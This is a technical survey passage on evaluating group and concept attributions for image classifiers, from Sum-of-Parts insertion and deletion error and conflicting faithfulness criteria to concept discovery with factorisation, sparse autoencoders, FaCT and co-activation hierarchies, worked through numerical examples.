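A concept hierarchy can give more stable scores than random groupings and still describe the classifier wrongly. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, offer a way to measure how well a set of group scores fits. Let $f^*$ be the function to explain and $x$ the picture, and let $x_S$ be the same picture with every feature outside the set $S$ replaced by zero. If group $G_i$ has the score $\alpha_i$, the insertion error for $S$ is

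$$\mathrm{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl|\, f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Bigr|$$

A group's score counts only when all its members are visible. Scores for single features are the special case in which every group has one member. The total insertion error is the sum of the errors over all subsets $S$ of the features, so four features give 16 subsets.

### Ears, snow, torso and sled

Suppose a classifier's "dogsled" score depends on four regions: ears (1), snow (2), torso (3) and sled (4). It gains 1 if the ears and the snow are both visible, and another 1 if the torso and the sled are. With $x_i = 1$ for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one, the score is $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. The best scores for single regions are 1/3 each:

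| Visible regions | Number of sets | Output | Sum of scores | Error per set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Two that work together | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1 |
| Two that don't | 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| Three | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Four | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | +1 |

The errors total 16/3. We can use the weights in the last column to prove that no other scores, even unequal ones, give a smaller total. If we subtract each set's sum of scores from its output, multiply the difference by the set's weight, and add up the results, the sum can't exceed the total error, because no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value. For any region, the weights of the sets that contain it sum to zero, so the scores cancel, leaving only the outputs, which give 2 × 1 + 4 × 1/3 + 2 = 16/3.

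Here is what different groupings achieve:

| Explanation | Scores | Total insertion error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every region | 0 each | 8 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 each | 8 |
| Best scores for single regions | 1/3 each | 16/3 |
| One group of all four | 2 | 6 |
| Dog {1, 3}, surroundings {2, 4} | 1 each | 4 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 each | 0 |

Grouping the ears with the torso and the snow with the sled, as most people would, credits the dog with 1, although a picture showing only the dog scores 0. This grouping also misses the 1 that the ears and snow produce without the other two regions. The last grouping makes neither mistake, but both groupings have scores of 1 and 1, so a reader could not tell from the scores which one matched the classifier.

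Shapley values do no better than zeros here, but this reflects the measure more than a weakness of Shapley values. They must add up to the full output of 2, whereas the best equal scores, 1/3 each, add up to only 4/3. You et al. also define a deletion error, which starts from the full picture and counts a group's score as lost once any member is removed. The lowest deletion error for single regions is again 16/3, but it requires scores of 2/3, so no single set of equal scores minimizes both errors.

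### The two theorems

The lower bound in You and colleagues' first theorem comes from the same argument with weights. They divide $d$ features into three equal sets, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The function gains 1 if everything in $A$ and $B$ is visible, and 1 if everything in $B$ and $C$ is. For any scores of single features,

$$\sum_S \mathrm{InsErr}(S) \;\geq\; \sum_S w_S\,\bigl[f^*(x_S) - f^*(0)\bigr]$$

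where the weights $w_S$ lie between −1 and 1 and, for each feature, the weights of the sets containing it sum to zero. The researchers found the best weights by computer for up to 20 features. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the bound grows exponentially with $d$.

The total error grows exponentially, but so does the number of sets, so the error per set can still be small. Giving every one of $d$ features a score of zero leaves a total error of $2 \times 2^{d/3}$. With 18 features, that is 128 across 262,144 sets, or less than 0.0005 per set. The published curve gives about 139 at 18 features, which is more than the error from all zeros, so the fit is rough.

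The companion result on deletion, which is more damaging to single-feature scores, concerns a function that equals 1 only when all $d$ features are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing ten, but additive scores can't predict both. At 20 features, the fitted curve implies an average error of about 0.18 for an output that is always 0 or 1.

By the second theorem, at most $m$ groups are enough to reduce both insertion and deletion error to zero for any polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different sets of features. In the proof, each set becomes a group, scored with the value of its terms. Those terms keep their value when the whole group is visible and vanish when any member is set to zero.

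These groups may overlap. In the first theorem's function, both contain all of $B$, which sibling regions in a part-whole tree can't do. Nested groups are easier for a tree to represent. A tree can reproduce all 16 outputs for the earlier husky photograph if the "dog" node holds the bonus of 3 as its own score, in addition to its parts' scores.

### What this means for an existing classifier

You and colleagues wrote the theorems for self-attributing networks, models whose output is a sum over groups:

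$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i(x)\, h(x_{G_i})$$

Here $h$ makes a prediction from one group and $\theta_i$ is the weight of that prediction. Unlike an ordinary classifier, such a model computes its output by adding up the group contributions, so the explanation is exact.

The lower bounds for self-attributing networks also apply to post-hoc methods such as LIME, because they hold for any scores assigned to the features of a single image, however those scores are computed. If an existing classifier responds to masking as one of these polynomials does, any scores for individual features will have at least the error given by the bound.

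Zero error is possible for any function of $d$ regions that are either visible or hidden, because the function can be written as a polynomial. But the polynomial may need up to $2^d - 1$ groups, which is 15 for four regions and 1,023 for ten. An explanation that long would just restate the classifier's outputs. A short, exact explanation exists only if the classifier has few interactions, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them. There is also no reason to expect these interactions to follow a human taxonomy, as the ears and snow illustrate.

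### Learning the groups

Sum-of-Parts avoids choosing groups by hand. It turns an existing classifier into a self-attributing one in three steps:

1. A trained attention module, which compares patches of the picture with each other, selects up to 20 groups. Each contains the highest-scoring 20 per cent of patches, about 39 of the 196 in a standard picture, and groups may share patches.
2. The original classifier, which stays frozen, makes a prediction from each group with all other patches blacked out.
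3. A second trained module gives each group a weight, which is zero for many groups. The output is the weighted sum of the predictions.

If three groups give "husky" logits of 8, 6 and 2 and have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, they contribute 4, 3 and 0 to the final logit of 7. Training uses only the class labels, with no outlines of objects or parts.

You et al. tested the method with a vision transformer on ImageNet-S. They compared it with ordinary attribution methods by keeping only the 20 per cent of patches each method ranked highest and having the classifier predict from those. The insertion and deletion scores measure the model's remaining confidence as a share of its confidence on the full image.

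| Method | Error rate | Overlap with object | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 0.391 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| LIME | 32.7% | 0.360 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| Grad-CAM | 45.5% | 0.398 | 0.817 | 0.416 |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.1% | 0.324 | 0.661 | 0.664 |

The original classifier had an error rate of only 9.7 per cent. Sum-of-Parts must therefore give a different answer on at least 17 per cent of the pictures. Its explanations describe the new model, so they can't account for the original predictions on those pictures.

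The comparison also allows Sum-of-Parts up to 20 groups and the other methods only one. The accuracy of Sum-of-Parts levels off at five groups. With two groups, its error rate is 6 percentage points higher, which would make it about 33 per cent, no better than SHAP with one group.

Sum-of-Parts also gets a perfect score on fidelity, which compares the model's probabilities with those implied by the sum of the attributions. But any attributions with the right sum would also score perfectly, even if they assigned everything to one random patch. The overlap of 0.630 is more informative because it shows that the groups tend to follow objects, though it doesn't show that they correspond to parts such as ears or heads. When people had to pick the predicted class from its highlighted groups, the results for different methods were too close and too noisy to show which method was best.

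Another risk is that the first module recognises the object and encodes its class in the shapes of the groups. A small convolutional network given only the shapes guessed the class correctly 0.10 per cent of the time, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A simpler linear model was correct 2.62 per cent of the time, so the shapes seem to carry some information about the class.

### What deletion and insertion tests assume

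Deletion tests often remove the top-ranked pixels in steps of 5 or 10 per cent, while insertion tests restore them in the same order to a blank or blurred picture. As *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, inserting the $k$ most important features is the same as removing all the others. Insertion is therefore deletion that starts with the least important features. A good deletion score means the classifier needed the top-ranked pixels, while a good insertion score means those pixels were enough.

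Both tests use only the order of the scores, so doubling the top score doesn't change the result. They also treat a fall in the output as proof of importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) objects that this credits suppressors, features that don't indicate the right answer but help the model cancel noise in another feature. Crediting them seems correct in a test of faithfulness, since the model does use them. Neither test checks whether the masked picture gets its score through the same internal computation as the original, which is a more serious gap that *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) identifies.

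The most troublesome assumption is that a classifier treats a masked region as missing. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that ordinary classifiers are not trained to interpret missing pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), masking random parts of an image quickly changed a ResNet-50's predictions, which made good and bad explanations hard to tell apart. Vision transformers were less affected, which is why You and colleagues consider blacked-out patches acceptable for theirs. Hesse and colleagues avoided the problem by training on images with missing parts, but doing this to a classifier already in use would change it.

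### How larger groups change the test

Removing pixels in groups creates fewer artificial edges, which are one reason altered images differ from the training images. Removing 400 scattered pixels creates up to 1,600 edges between original and replaced pixels, while removing a 20-by-20 square creates only 80. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that isolated masked pixels contribute to the fall in the class score, apart from the effect of losing the information they contained. A method with scattered high scores may therefore do well on the deletion test just because removing those pixels damages the image more.

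Masking larger regions causes other problems. In the same vision transformers that tolerated missing patches, masking random super-pixels had a greater effect than masking random patches of 16 by 16 pixels, probably because the super-pixels were larger. The outline of a large masked region can also reveal what was there, so a grey patch shaped like two pointed ears is still evidence of ears.

The result also depends on what replaces a removed region. LIME's default is the region's average colour, and *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) warns that this may leave an evenly coloured region practically unchanged. The snow in the husky picture would stay white, and the test would wrongly suggest that the classifier ignored it. Painting removed regions black hides the snow but assumes that black favours no class. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight simple fills on a picture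 of a band-aid, and none identified the band-aid as the most important region, but a method that painted in realistic content did. However, such a method may also paint back what was removed, such as the ears on a dog's head.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, note that methods that produce explanations and tests that evaluate them use the same range of fills for removed pixels. The choice of fill can change which method ranks first. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Grad-CAM and an attention-based method were the top two on deletion for breast MRI scans, but their order depended on the fill. You et al. describe their results as consistent after switching from black to random colours. Sum-of-Parts stayed first, but its lead over SHAP on insertion shrank from 0.052 to 0.001.

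The size of the groups also affects the two tests in opposite ways. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) scored pictures on grids from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10 cells. Finer grids did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion. The paper suggests that a spread-out map helps on insertion because the test starts far from any real picture and such a map restores more of the context. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion tends to favour broader maps, and it avoids ranking methods by insertion alone. Moving up a concept hierarchy could therefore raise the insertion score and worsen the deletion score whether or not the concepts suit the classifier.

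Even the test procedure is unclear for groups. If a test removes one region of the husky image per step, the first step removes the snow (75 per cent of the picture) when regions are ranked by sum, but the eyes (0.5 per cent) when they are ranked by mean. If a test instead removes a fixed number of pixels per step, the tester has to choose the order of pixels within each region. You et al. grow or shrink all groups at once, so their figures aren't comparable with those from ordinary tests.

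They also argue that deletion is biased towards models that use few features. Suppose one model uses only the flower in the top left corner, and another averages evidence from several flowers. Removing the top-scoring flower takes away all the evidence for the first model's prediction but barely affects the second model's, even if both explanations are exact.

### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

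Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, report that different ways of perturbing pixels give conflicting rankings of attribution methods. Better fills won't remove all such conflicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a function of four features that has no randomness and no unfamiliar images. They compare three criteria:

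- Infidelity: the average squared difference between each feature's score and the drop in output when that feature is removed. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency: the drop when only the two top-scoring features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness: the drop when those two features are removed. Higher is better.

The full output is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The researchers evaluate three explanations of this output:

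| Scores | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one criterion, and any two criteria rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. Feature 1 matters most in the full input, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, while features 2 and 3 alone produce 7.

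Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published faithfulness criteria in a common form and find that they express three kinds of claim. Some criteria require the scores to predict changes in the output. Others, including deletion tests, require the output to change when the top features do. The rest, including insertion tests, require the top features to be enough to produce the output, or the remaining features to make little difference to it. They conclude that "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies which claim is meant, and that the choice of claim should depend on how the explanation will be used. They analyze only criteria that compare outputs, so they leave open whether a faithful explanation must also match the internal computation.

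### What a group score hides

Whether coarsening makes an explanation less faithful depends on the claim too. Suppose the claim is about single features, and an explanation can give only one score to each group, shared by all its members. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) makes this assumption for pixels in the same super-pixel. Applied to Shanklin and colleagues' four features, the best shared scores give these results:

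| Grouping | Shared scores | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 |
| {1}, {2, 3, 4} | 12, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 7.5, 7.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 10.25 |
| All together | 4.5 each | 19.25 |

Infidelity is the variation within groups, so merging groups can never lower it. The increase depends on which features share a group. Separating feature 1 from the rest loses almost no faithfulness, but pairing it with feature 2 hides that one matters four times as much as the other. Grouping features with opposing effects, such as the torso's fur and legs, is worse because the effects can cancel and leave both parts with a score of zero.

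Coarsening can also reveal dependencies that finer attributions miss. If a classifier needs only one of the husky's two ears, hiding either ear alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Hiding both ears changes the output, which shows that the classifier depends on them.

The usual defence of a coarse score is that it is enough for a coarse question. Someone who asks whether a classifier relies on the dog or the background doesn't need to know which ear mattered, and a score that correctly predicts the effect of hiding the whole dog is faithful for that purpose. Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion supports this defence, as long as readers know which question the score is meant for. A score of zero for "torso" may correctly mean that hiding the torso leaves the output unchanged, but parts of the torso may still matter.

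One of Shanklin and colleagues' examples shows how a score can mislead when it doesn't measure what people need to know. US lenders must give rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors and reporting the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

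Merging credit history and credit use into one factor would give that factor a score of 4 and rank it first. The applicant would correctly learn which part of the record counted most, but not that fixing either one would be enough, or which one to check for errors.

### Comparing levels of a hierarchy

To compare levels fairly, researchers have to test them on the same cases. The table does this for the husky photograph with the bonus of 3. It compares the actual drop in the class score with the drops predicted by two sets of Shapley values, one calculated for the four separate regions and the other calculated after merging the ears and eyes into a head. The second set has no separate scores for ears and eyes, so each gets half of the head's 4.5.

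| Region hidden | Actual drop | Four regions | Head as one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Eyes | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Torso | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Head | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Whole dog | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Merging improves the predictions for the eyes and the torso but worsens those for the ears and, surprisingly, the head itself. If the researchers had tested the first explanation only on small regions and the second only on large ones, they could not have told whether a difference in accuracy came from the quality of the scores or the difficulty of the questions.

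A fair comparison also requires the same classifier and explained output, because a map for "husky" and a map for "dog" describe different functions. The test should remove equal areas at each step, with the same fill and similarly shaped holes. Otherwise, a coarse explanation may score better by damaging the image more. Methods that query the classifier should use the same number of evaluations. The number and sizes of the groups also matter, so a named grouping should be compared with random groupings of the same sizes, as it should be for stability.

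Finally, the questions should include both small and large regions, with separate results for each, because a single average would depend on how many of each the researchers chose. In the table, the four-region explanation has a lower mean squared error than the merged one over all six rows (2.2 against 2.5), but a higher error on the torso, dog and background alone (1.3 against 0.75).

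## Learning concept directions and building hierarchies from them

The groupings tested so far came from people, segmentation software or the scores of image regions. Researchers can also derive groups from a network's activations. They find concept directions without labelled examples, then work out which concepts belong under which others.

### Clusters and factors

Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues published in 2019, was an early method of this kind. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and where it falls short. ACE cuts pictures of one class into super-pixels, runs each super-pixel through the network and clusters the activations. A cluster of snow patches, for example, becomes a concept, and TCAV scores its direction. The network accepts only pictures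 of a fixed size, so ACE crops each super-pixel, fills in the surroundings with an average colour and enlarges the result, which makes an ear look as big as a torso. ACE also discards outlying super-pixels and clusters without measuring how much information it loses.

CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses square patches, so it needs no fill. It puts the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per patch and one column per channel, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

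$$A \approx UV, \qquad \min_{U \geq 0,\; V \geq 0} \|A - UV\|^2$$

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the matrix of patch activations as a product $UV$. Each row of $V$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one patch. Because neither matrix has negative entries, the concepts' contributions to the activations cannot cancel each other.

Suppose there are three channels and two concepts, with "fur" as $(1, 1, 0)$ and "snow" as $(0, 1, 2)$. A patch with 2 units of fur and 1 of snow has activations $2 \times (1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 3, 2)$.

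CRAFT builds its hierarchy by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer, because a later layer may merge things that the earlier one kept apart. For example, it takes the patches with the most "fur" and factorises their activations from an earlier layer. This might split "fur" into "long fur" and "short fur", but it might equally separate fur on snow from fur on grass, because the factorisation doesn't distinguish kinds, parts and backgrounds. CRAFT also learns its concepts separately for each class, so the "fur" of huskies and the "fur" of malamutes are different directions with no link between them. Newer methods mostly use ACE and CRAFT as baselines.

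### Scoring a learned concept

Once activations are a sum of concepts, an attribution method can treat the amounts as its input features. If a patch contains an amount $u_k$ of the concept with direction $v_k$, and $g$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations, a simple score is

$$s_k = u_k\,(v_k \cdot g)$$

In the fur and snow example, suppose the class score weights the three channels by $(2, 1, -1)$. Each unit of fur adds 3 and each unit of snow subtracts 1, so the patch's two units of fur contribute +6 and its one unit of snow contributes −1. These contributions sum to 5, which matches the sum over the channels, $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 - 1 \times 2 = 5$.

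The sum is exact because the example has no reconstruction error and only a weighted sum after the layer. Concepts usually don't reconstruct real activations fully, and with more layers after the concept layer, the gradient can change as the concept amounts change. CRAFT handles later layers with Sobol indices. It varies the amounts of all concepts at random and measures how much of the variation in the output each one causes. These indices have no sign, so they can't show that snow counts against the class. They also need many model evaluations, which is manageable for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

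### HU-MCD: clearer segments and a measured remainder

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) represents each concept by several directions instead of one. It splits the last layer's activations into a part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers. Only a weighted sum follows that layer, so the parts' scores add up to the class score. MCD also reports completeness, the share of the classifier's final weights that the concepts account for. This measure is unrelated to completeness in Integrated Gradients. A published example for police vans used just enough concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5.

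Grobrügge and colleagues found MCD's concepts hard to recognise, since its heatmaps follow a coarse grid rather than the outlines of things. Their version, HU-MCD, works in four steps:

1. The Segment Anything Model cuts 400 pictures of a class into segments.
2. A ResNet-50 processes each segment with a masking scheme that carries the mask through the layers, so that the network mostly ignores what lies outside it.
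3. A clustering algorithm groups the segments by their activations, with as many clusters as a typical picture has segments.
4. Principal component analysis finds the main directions within each cluster, and these define the concept.

The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports 11 to 20 clusters for each of ten ImageNet classes. Completeness ranges from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans, so about a fifth to a third of the weights lie outside the concepts. Classes with more clusters tended to have higher completeness, as expected, since more directions cover more of the space.

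The researchers asked 41 people to match a highlighted region in a new picture to one of five concepts from the same class. Each person did this five times for each of the three methods.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

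HU-MCD's lead is large, although it is uncertain how well participants would do by guessing. Grobrügge and colleagues put the chance level at 20 per cent, but participants could pick up to three of the five candidates. The task also tests whether regions look alike to people. Clean outlines from a segmenter trained on human annotations would help with that even if the classifier ignored the concept.

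Tests on the classifier therefore matter too. On 500 pictures, HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD when the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance, and better than or about as well as MCD when they inserted them. The masking scheme also did better than filling the surroundings with grey. Cropping and enlarging the grey-filled segments made little further difference, which suggests that the fill caused most of the loss in performance, although the researchers conclude from the same result in the supplement that scale matters a great deal.

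HU-MCD also found human hands among its concepts for "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold frogs for photographs. A hierarchy of animal parts would not have included hands.

*ConEx*, from 2026, similarly uses masks suited to the network's architecture to keep noise from the segments out of its concepts. It learns concept activation vectors for each class and maps where each concept appears and how much it contributes. Elisha and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on faithfulness, segmentation and concept quality. They measure concept quality with two metrics of their own, Vector-Concept Match and Concept-Class Match. Because the concepts are specific to a class, as in CRAFT, someone would still have to connect one breed's "floppy ears" with another's before placing both under "dog".

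### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn one dictionary for all classes. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$, computes a list of feature activations $u$, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW + b), \qquad \min \sum_x \Bigl[\|x - uV\|^2 + \lambda\|u\|_1\Bigr]$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. As in CRAFT, the rows of $V$ are concept directions and $u$ contains the amount of each concept. The penalty $\lambda\|u\|_1$, a constant times the sum of the amounts, pushes most of them to zero. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest amounts.

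Sparsity makes large dictionaries possible. With 512 channels and 8,192 concepts, infinitely many combinations of concepts can rebuild the same activation vector, and most would mix hundreds of concepts. Limiting an SAE to 12 concepts per vector forces training to find directions that each explain a lot of the activation where they occur. An SAE also processes a new image in one pass, without the optimisation that a factorisation requires.

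The dictionary isn't unique, though. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of the same size trained on the same layer with different values of $k$. Their stability score, where 1 means identical dictionaries, was 0.76 for an early layer and 0.70 for a late one. Any hierarchy built on such a dictionary could change when the dictionary does.

### FaCT: concept scores that add up

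Parchami-Araghi and colleagues wanted exact concept scores at any layer, not just the last. They use B-cos networks, in which a unit with a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1 returns

$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 2$, $\hat w = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. For this input, the unit behaves like a weighted sum with weights $(0.6, 0)$. No layer adds a constant, so the full stack of layers also reduces to a single weighted sum for each picture.

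FaCT inserts an SAE without bias terms into such a network and passes only the reconstructed activations to the later layers. The class score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is the sum of contributions from pixels. In one picture of a school bus, "yellow" contributed 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" score.

Even when the contributions sum exactly to the score, removing a concept can change the score by a different amount than its contribution. In the example with $x = (3, 4)$, the second input contributes 0, but removing it raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests on 400 pictures from 50 classes. Deleting concepts in the order of their contributions lowered the class score faster than using gradients or Sobol indices. Part of the steep drop in early layers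 came from a few concepts that were active in every picture, but ordering by contribution still lowered the score faster when those concepts were kept. The researchers could compute only a rough version of the Sobol indices, and even that took over 32,000 evaluations per picture.

This exactness requires a different model, so FaCT can't explain an ordinary classifier that is already in use. Inserting the SAE lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points compared with the B-cos network.

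To test whether the concepts made sense to people, 38 volunteers rated 200 of FaCT's concepts and 60 ordinary channels on a five-point scale, and found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable. For half of their ratings of FaCT's concepts, the volunteers saw heatmaps showing where each concept was active. Early-layer concepts scored about 0.5 points higher on average with heatmaps, but this comparison covers only concepts rated 2.5 or lower without them, each by about four people. Concepts picked for their low ratings would probably have scored higher with another group of people even without heatmaps.

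A shared dictionary also helps explain mistakes. When FaCT misclassified a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports. CRAFT instead produced a separate but similar "floor" concept for each sport.

The same arithmetic connects concepts in different layers. In the school bus network, an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9 per cent of the activation of a later "wheel" concept. The resulting hierarchy links each concept to the earlier concepts the network computes it from, and needn't match a hierarchy of kinds or parts. For example, a wheel isn't a kind of curve, and "yellow" could contribute to both "taxi" and "banana".

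### Parents from co-activation

A simpler way to get a hierarchy from a dictionary is to look at which concepts are active together. If "bird" is active almost whenever "hen" is, but "hen" is rarely active when "bird" is, "bird" is probably the more general concept. The rule makes $u$ a parent of $v$ if $u$ is active in at least a fraction $\tau$ of the cases where $v$ is active.

Suppose "hen" is active in 100 pictures and "bird" in 1,000, with both active in 95. The two possible links are:

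| Proposed link | Share | Link at $\tau = 0.9$? |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" as parent of "hen" | 95/100 = 0.95 | yes |
| "Hen" as parent of "bird" | 95/1,000 = 0.095 | no |

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, use a weighted version of this rule in what they call a concept foundation model:

$$C_{uv} = \frac{\sum_{p:\,u,v \text{ active}} a_v(p)}{\sum_{p:\,v \text{ active}} a_v(p)}$$

where $a_v(p)$ is the activation of $v$ at patch $p$. Strong activations count for more than weak ones. If "hen" has an activation of 1 in the 95 shared cases and 5 in the other five, the share falls from 0.95 to 95/120, or 0.79. That is below 0.9 but above the 0.75 that Wittenmayer and colleagues chose after inspecting the resulting hierarchies.

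Co-occurrence alone can produce false parents. If "husky" is active in 100 pictures and 92 of them also contain snow, the rule makes "snow" the parent of "husky". Checking the reverse direction doesn't reveal the error, because most snow pictures contain no husky, just as most bird pictures contain no hen. Wittenmayer and colleagues give a similar example with "field" and "cow".

Their remedy is to count patches instead of pictures. Suppose "husky" is active on 3,000 patches, and "snow" is active on 150 of these, along the dog's outline. The share is only 0.05, so the link between "husky" and "snow" disappears. "Dog" would be active on nearly all 3,000 patches, so its link to "husky" remains.

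This works only if each patch's activations describe what is at that patch. As the tests of part-based classifiers showed, a vision transformer's patches also carry information from elsewhere in the picture, so the concept "snow" might be active at a patch on the dog's back. The concept foundation model uses a modified version of CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in the same space. The modified version averages each patch with others that look similar, which should reduce the mixing of dog and snow.

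Counting patches also fails to distinguish parts from subtypes. An ear lies within a dog, so "dog" is active wherever "ear" is and becomes its parent, just as it becomes the parent of "husky". Wittenmayer and colleagues accept both kinds of link, and would put both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" under "turtle". Combining scores requires separating the two kinds again, because only parts divide an object into pieces.

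Three other patterns cause trouble:

- A concept that is active everywhere, like the few that FaCT found in every picture, becomes a parent of all the others. Dividing the share by how often the parent is active overall would expose it, but would not expose "snow", which is rare in general and common around huskies.
- Two near-copies of the same concept become each other's parents, which creates a loop. Wittenmayer and colleagues say only that their graph typically has none.
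- If "bird" stops firing for hens because "hen" already covers them, a failure called absorption, the correct link disappears.

In a user study, participants rated most linked pairs as "mostly" or "fully" related, but these ratings don't show which concept is the parent. A language model used to check 1,000 linked pairs classified 376 as having a clear direction, and 300 of those classifications matched the graph.

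### A tree from class embeddings

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, build a hierarchy of classes instead of SAE features. They average the CLIP vectors of all training pictures in a class, then repeatedly merge the two closest groups using Ward's method. This picks the merge that adds the least variation within groups:

$$\Delta(A, B) = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2$$

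where $n$ is the number of classes in a group and $\mu$ their mean. Take four classes on a line, with husky at 0, malamute at 1, cat at 4 and truck at 12. Merging husky and malamute costs 0.5, the least of any pair. Adding the cat to them costs 8.2, compared with 32 for pairing the cat with the truck. The truck joins last, at a cost of about 80. The result is a tree with nodes that we might call "dog", "animal" and "everything". Wang and Paschke then remove merges with small costs, which leaves fewer nodes with more branches.

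The method does not use WordNet because classes that are close in meaning may not look alike. But a class average includes backgrounds as well as objects. If most husky pictures contain snow, "husky" may be closer to "snowmobile" than to "pug". The tree also reflects how CLIP represents the classes, so it may not suit a different classifier.

The tree becomes part of a new classifier. For each node, a language model proposes concepts, such as "thick fur", and a selection step narrows them to a short list. The node compares the picture with each concept's text and uses a weighted sum of the scores to give each branch a probability. A class's probability is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, apart from a calibration factor. If the classifier gives 0.95 to "animal", then 0.9 to "dog" and 0.6 to "husky", the product is about 0.51.

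Attribution therefore gives a separate set of concept scores at each level. "Fur" can explain why the classifier labeled the picture "dog", and "eyes" can explain why it labeled the picture "husky", much as the superclass maps separated these two questions. The low value of 0.6 also shows that most of the uncertainty is about the breed.

The short lists are also meant to limit how much a classifier can exploit information in the concept scores that has nothing to do with the concepts' names. Wang and Paschke give the example of a model that recognises cats through "body paint" and "doors". Once there are about as many concepts as dimensions in the CLIP vectors, even random words can give high accuracy, because together their scores preserve nearly everything in the picture. A path through a tree uses fewer concepts, and Wang and Paschke report that their models match the accuracy of flat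 ones while relying less on such information.

### Hierarchies built into training

Co-activation and Ward clustering look for structure after training. Other methods change the SAE so that it learns general and specific concepts in different places.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, orders its features and requires the first few to rebuild the activations on their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \|x - u_{1:l_j}V\|^2$$

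where $u_{1:l_j}$ keeps the first $l_j$ features and sets the rest to zero. The concept foundation model uses six such sets, and the smallest has only about 66 of the 8,192 features.

The earlier photograph, with activations $(8, 3)$, shows why this favours general concepts. Suppose the direction $(1, 0)$ represents "dog" and $(0, 1)$ represents "husky beyond dog". With "dog" first, the one-feature version has an error of $3^2 = 9$ and the two-feature version has none. In the opposite order, the one-feature error is $8^2 = 64$. Training therefore puts "dog" first and uses the later feature to reconstruct what remains.

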